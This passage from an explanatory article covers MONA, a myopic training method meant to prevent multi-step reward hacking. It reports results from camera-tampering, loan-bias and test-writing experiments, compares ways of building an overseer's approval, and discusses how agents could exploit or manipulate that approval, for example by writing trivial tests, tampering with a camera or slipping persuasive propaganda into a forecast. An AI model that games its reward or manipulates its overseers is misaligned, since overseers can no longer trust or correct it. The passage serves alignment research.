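The researchers repeated the comparison with a neural network trained by PPO. Using the published data, Heath (2026) calculated in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* that ordinary training ended with tampering 91.5% of the time and the intended behaviour 7.7% of the time, while MONA ended with tampering 0% of the time and the intended behaviour 99.9% of the time. In another test, MONA started from a network that always tampered, and the network unlearned the habit about as quickly as a new network learned the task. Since this network had already discovered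 the hack, MONA must change which behaviour training reinforces.

### When the approval depends on outcomes

The loan experiment included a second version of MONA. After the agent's first step, a frozen model completed the episode, and the score of that model's decision served as the approval for the agent's step. The agent still optimized only one step at a time, but its decisions again depended on nationality.

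The coding task shows why this can happen. Suppose a frozen model writes a program for each set of tests, and the approval is the share of tests the program passes. If its programs pass 95% of trivial tests and 70% of thorough ones, trivial tests earn more approval. The agent doesn't need to plan ahead to learn to write trivial tests, because the approval already includes the reward for the later part of the hack. This happens even though the frozen model isn't trying to cheat.

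An overseer who had to explain why a test was useful would have no reason to prefer trivial tests. The forecast protects against hacks the overseer doesn't foresee. A simulated outcome removes this protection because it rewards whatever leads to a high score. Farquhar and colleagues list six ways to construct the approval, roughly from safest to least safe.

| Source of the approval | Main drawback |
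|---|---|
| The overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves | The agent can use only plans that the overseer could carry out |
| The overseer predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | The overseer may misjudge the action |
| A stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, makes the forecast | The predictor may foresee a successful hack and approve it |
| The overseer finishes the task, usually in a simulator, and uses the resulting reward | The agent may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
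| The agent finishes the task in a simulator | Any hack that works in the simulator earns approval |
| The agent finishes the task in the real environment | This is ordinary reinforcement learning |

The researchers expect the second option to be the right choice in many cases, and their main experiments used this kind of approval. The ranking is supported mostly by argument. The loan experiment tested something close to the fourth option, and they left the rest for future work.

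The third option shows that even a pure forecast can mislead the overseer. Traders in a prediction market earn money by predicting the reward correctly, whether or not the agent deserves it. If they notice that a hack will succeed, they will predict a high reward, and the overseer will approve the hack without knowing that it is one. The overseer therefore needs forecasts of how well the agent will do the task, which may differ from how much reward the agent will get.

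### Accurate scores and safe approval

The rule against using outcomes excludes many of the best methods for training progress scores. For example, Xi and colleagues' AgentPRM learns from the agent's own completed episodes, so its labels are near the bottom of the table.

*Rome Wasn't Built in One Turn* (2026) gives designers more reason to use such labels. It studies agents that play Freeciv, a long strategy game in which the current score often doesn't match the eventual result. Language-model judges without special training also struggle to recognize these misleading positions. The researchers therefore saved positions, replayed the game from them, and trained a judge on what happened. This judge ranked positions by their future value more reliably, and agents trained with it as a dense reward benefited most in the middle of the game. Over full games, combining the judge with simpler signals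 worked better.

*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, describes a similar weakness in process reward models. They tend to reward steps for looking plausible instead of being correct, unless something ties their training to facts, such as a search that checks each step. An overseer who relies on judgment alone may make the same mistake.

Using outcomes makes a score more accurate, but approval that depends on outcomes brings back the incentive that MONA removes. The risk is smaller when the outcome is a good measure of what people want. In Freeciv, the rules determine the result, so training a judge on replays carries little of this risk. When an agent writes its own tests, passing them is weak evidence of success, and a judge trained on that outcome will learn to give easy tests higher scores.

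The camera experiment supports this distinction. Its approval came from a value function, but the researchers calculated that function for the intended reward, with a penalty for the second box. The danger comes from training a value function on a flawed reward, not from using one. A designer who knew the correct reward would have less need for MONA.

The same distinction affects Choudhury's relabelling, which relied on ALFWorld to check whether the agent had really succeeded. If the agent has learned to fake success, new episodes will contain more faked successes with good labels, and each round of relabelling will train the scorer to rate them more highly.

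### An overseer that has to learn

The forecasts in the camera experiment came from an exact calculation, which a real overseer couldn't do. Heath replaced them with two simple classifiers trained on sampled steps. One predicts the probability that the agent will do what the designers intended, and the other the probability that it will tamper with the camera. The approval is the first probability minus the second.

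The best agent trained this way never tampered, but it did what the designers intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% for the agent trained with exact approval. The absence of tampering is weak evidence of safety, because an agent that rarely gets one box into the hole has little opportunity to get two in. Heath points out that the learned approval may have been too weak to teach the agent anything.

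The best agent also trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment, and most settings had only one run. With more training, the agent might learn the task or learn to tamper. A classifier that predicts tampering also needs examples of tampering. These give the overseer knowledge of the hack, which MONA is supposed to make unnecessary.

### What short-sighted training gives up

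MONA's most obvious drawback is that the agent won't learn good strategies that its overseer can't foresee. AlphaGo's 37th move would have earned little approval from experts who thought it was a blunder. The overseer's job is also harder. If an agent sends an email, ordinary training can base the reward on the reply, while a MONA overseer has to judge the email at once. Training AlphaGo this way would have required someone to judge the long-term value of every move.

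Farquhar and colleagues accept this drawback but argue that an overseer can often recognize a good plan without being able to produce it, so the agent may still do much better than the overseer would alone. Overseers can also spend far more time on a forecast than the agent spends on an action, and they can ask the agent to explain itself, although that gives it another chance to mislead them. When outcomes are decades away, someone has to forecast them anyway.

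In January 2025 the researchers did not recommend MONA for the systems of the time, which they thought developers could still monitor and correct. They made an exception where even rare, disguised failures would be unacceptable. They argued that training against a weak monitor selects for the failures it misses, much as a weak antibiotic selects for resistant bacteria.

A MONA agent can still hack its reward within a single step. After writing its tests, for example, it could write a program that recognizes each test and returns the expected answer. The researchers' practical solution is to limit each step to what the overseer can judge accurately, since a short action is usually easier to check than a long plan. For a very capable agent, however, a safe step may have to be so short that it severely limits what the agent can do. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google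 DeepMind's account of its safety research, likewise acknowledges that myopic training reduces performance and that a very powerful agent could still exploit the overseer's approval, but it predicts that the method will leave much less room for reward hacking.

### Does short-sighted training produce short-sighted agents?

Richard Ngo questioned the value of myopic training in 2020, as Farquhar and colleagues note. One argument against it is mathematical. Let M(s,a) be the approval for action a in state s, and define an ordinary reward

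R(s,a,s′) = M(s,a) − γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′).

Rearranging this gives M(s,a) = R(s,a,s′) + γ maxₐ′ M(s′,a′), which is the equation for the optimal Q-function. An agent that maximizes M one step at a time therefore makes the same choices as an agent that maximizes R over the whole episode. Although the first agent is trained on single steps, it may have to think many steps ahead to predict what a far-sighted overseer will approve, just as the second may have to think ahead to collect later rewards.

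The equivalence holds only while the agent can't interfere with the rewards. If one action now would raise every later reward, an agent trained on whole episodes has a strong incentive to take it, while a MONA agent gains only what the action adds to its current reward. The incentive theorem describes this difference in what training reinforces, not how the agent thinks.

For the same reason, Farquhar and colleagues don't claim that a MONA agent will never carry out a multi-step hack. A model may have long-term aims from other training, which MONA doesn't remove. An agent may also begin a hack by accident if its first steps look good to the overseer, though the researchers consider accidental hacks much less dangerous than hacks that training actively searches for. A shorter horizon also isn't always less effective. The researchers construct a small decision problem in which a one-step agent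 earns 91 and a two-step agent ends up with −91.

Another objection is that a useful forecast may expose the overseer to manipulation. Suppose an agent writes a novel one paragraph at a time and plans to include propaganda in later chapters. To judge whether the current paragraph will lead to a good novel, the overseer has to imagine those chapters in some detail, and the imagined propaganda may be persuasive enough to raise the rating. A vaguer forecast would avoid this but might miss what makes the plan good. Manipulation may depend on exact wording more than a good plot does, in which case a rough forecast would be both safe and useful. A rough forecast is less likely to work for a task such as designing a rocket, where the overseer has to foresee why a particular bolt will matter months later.
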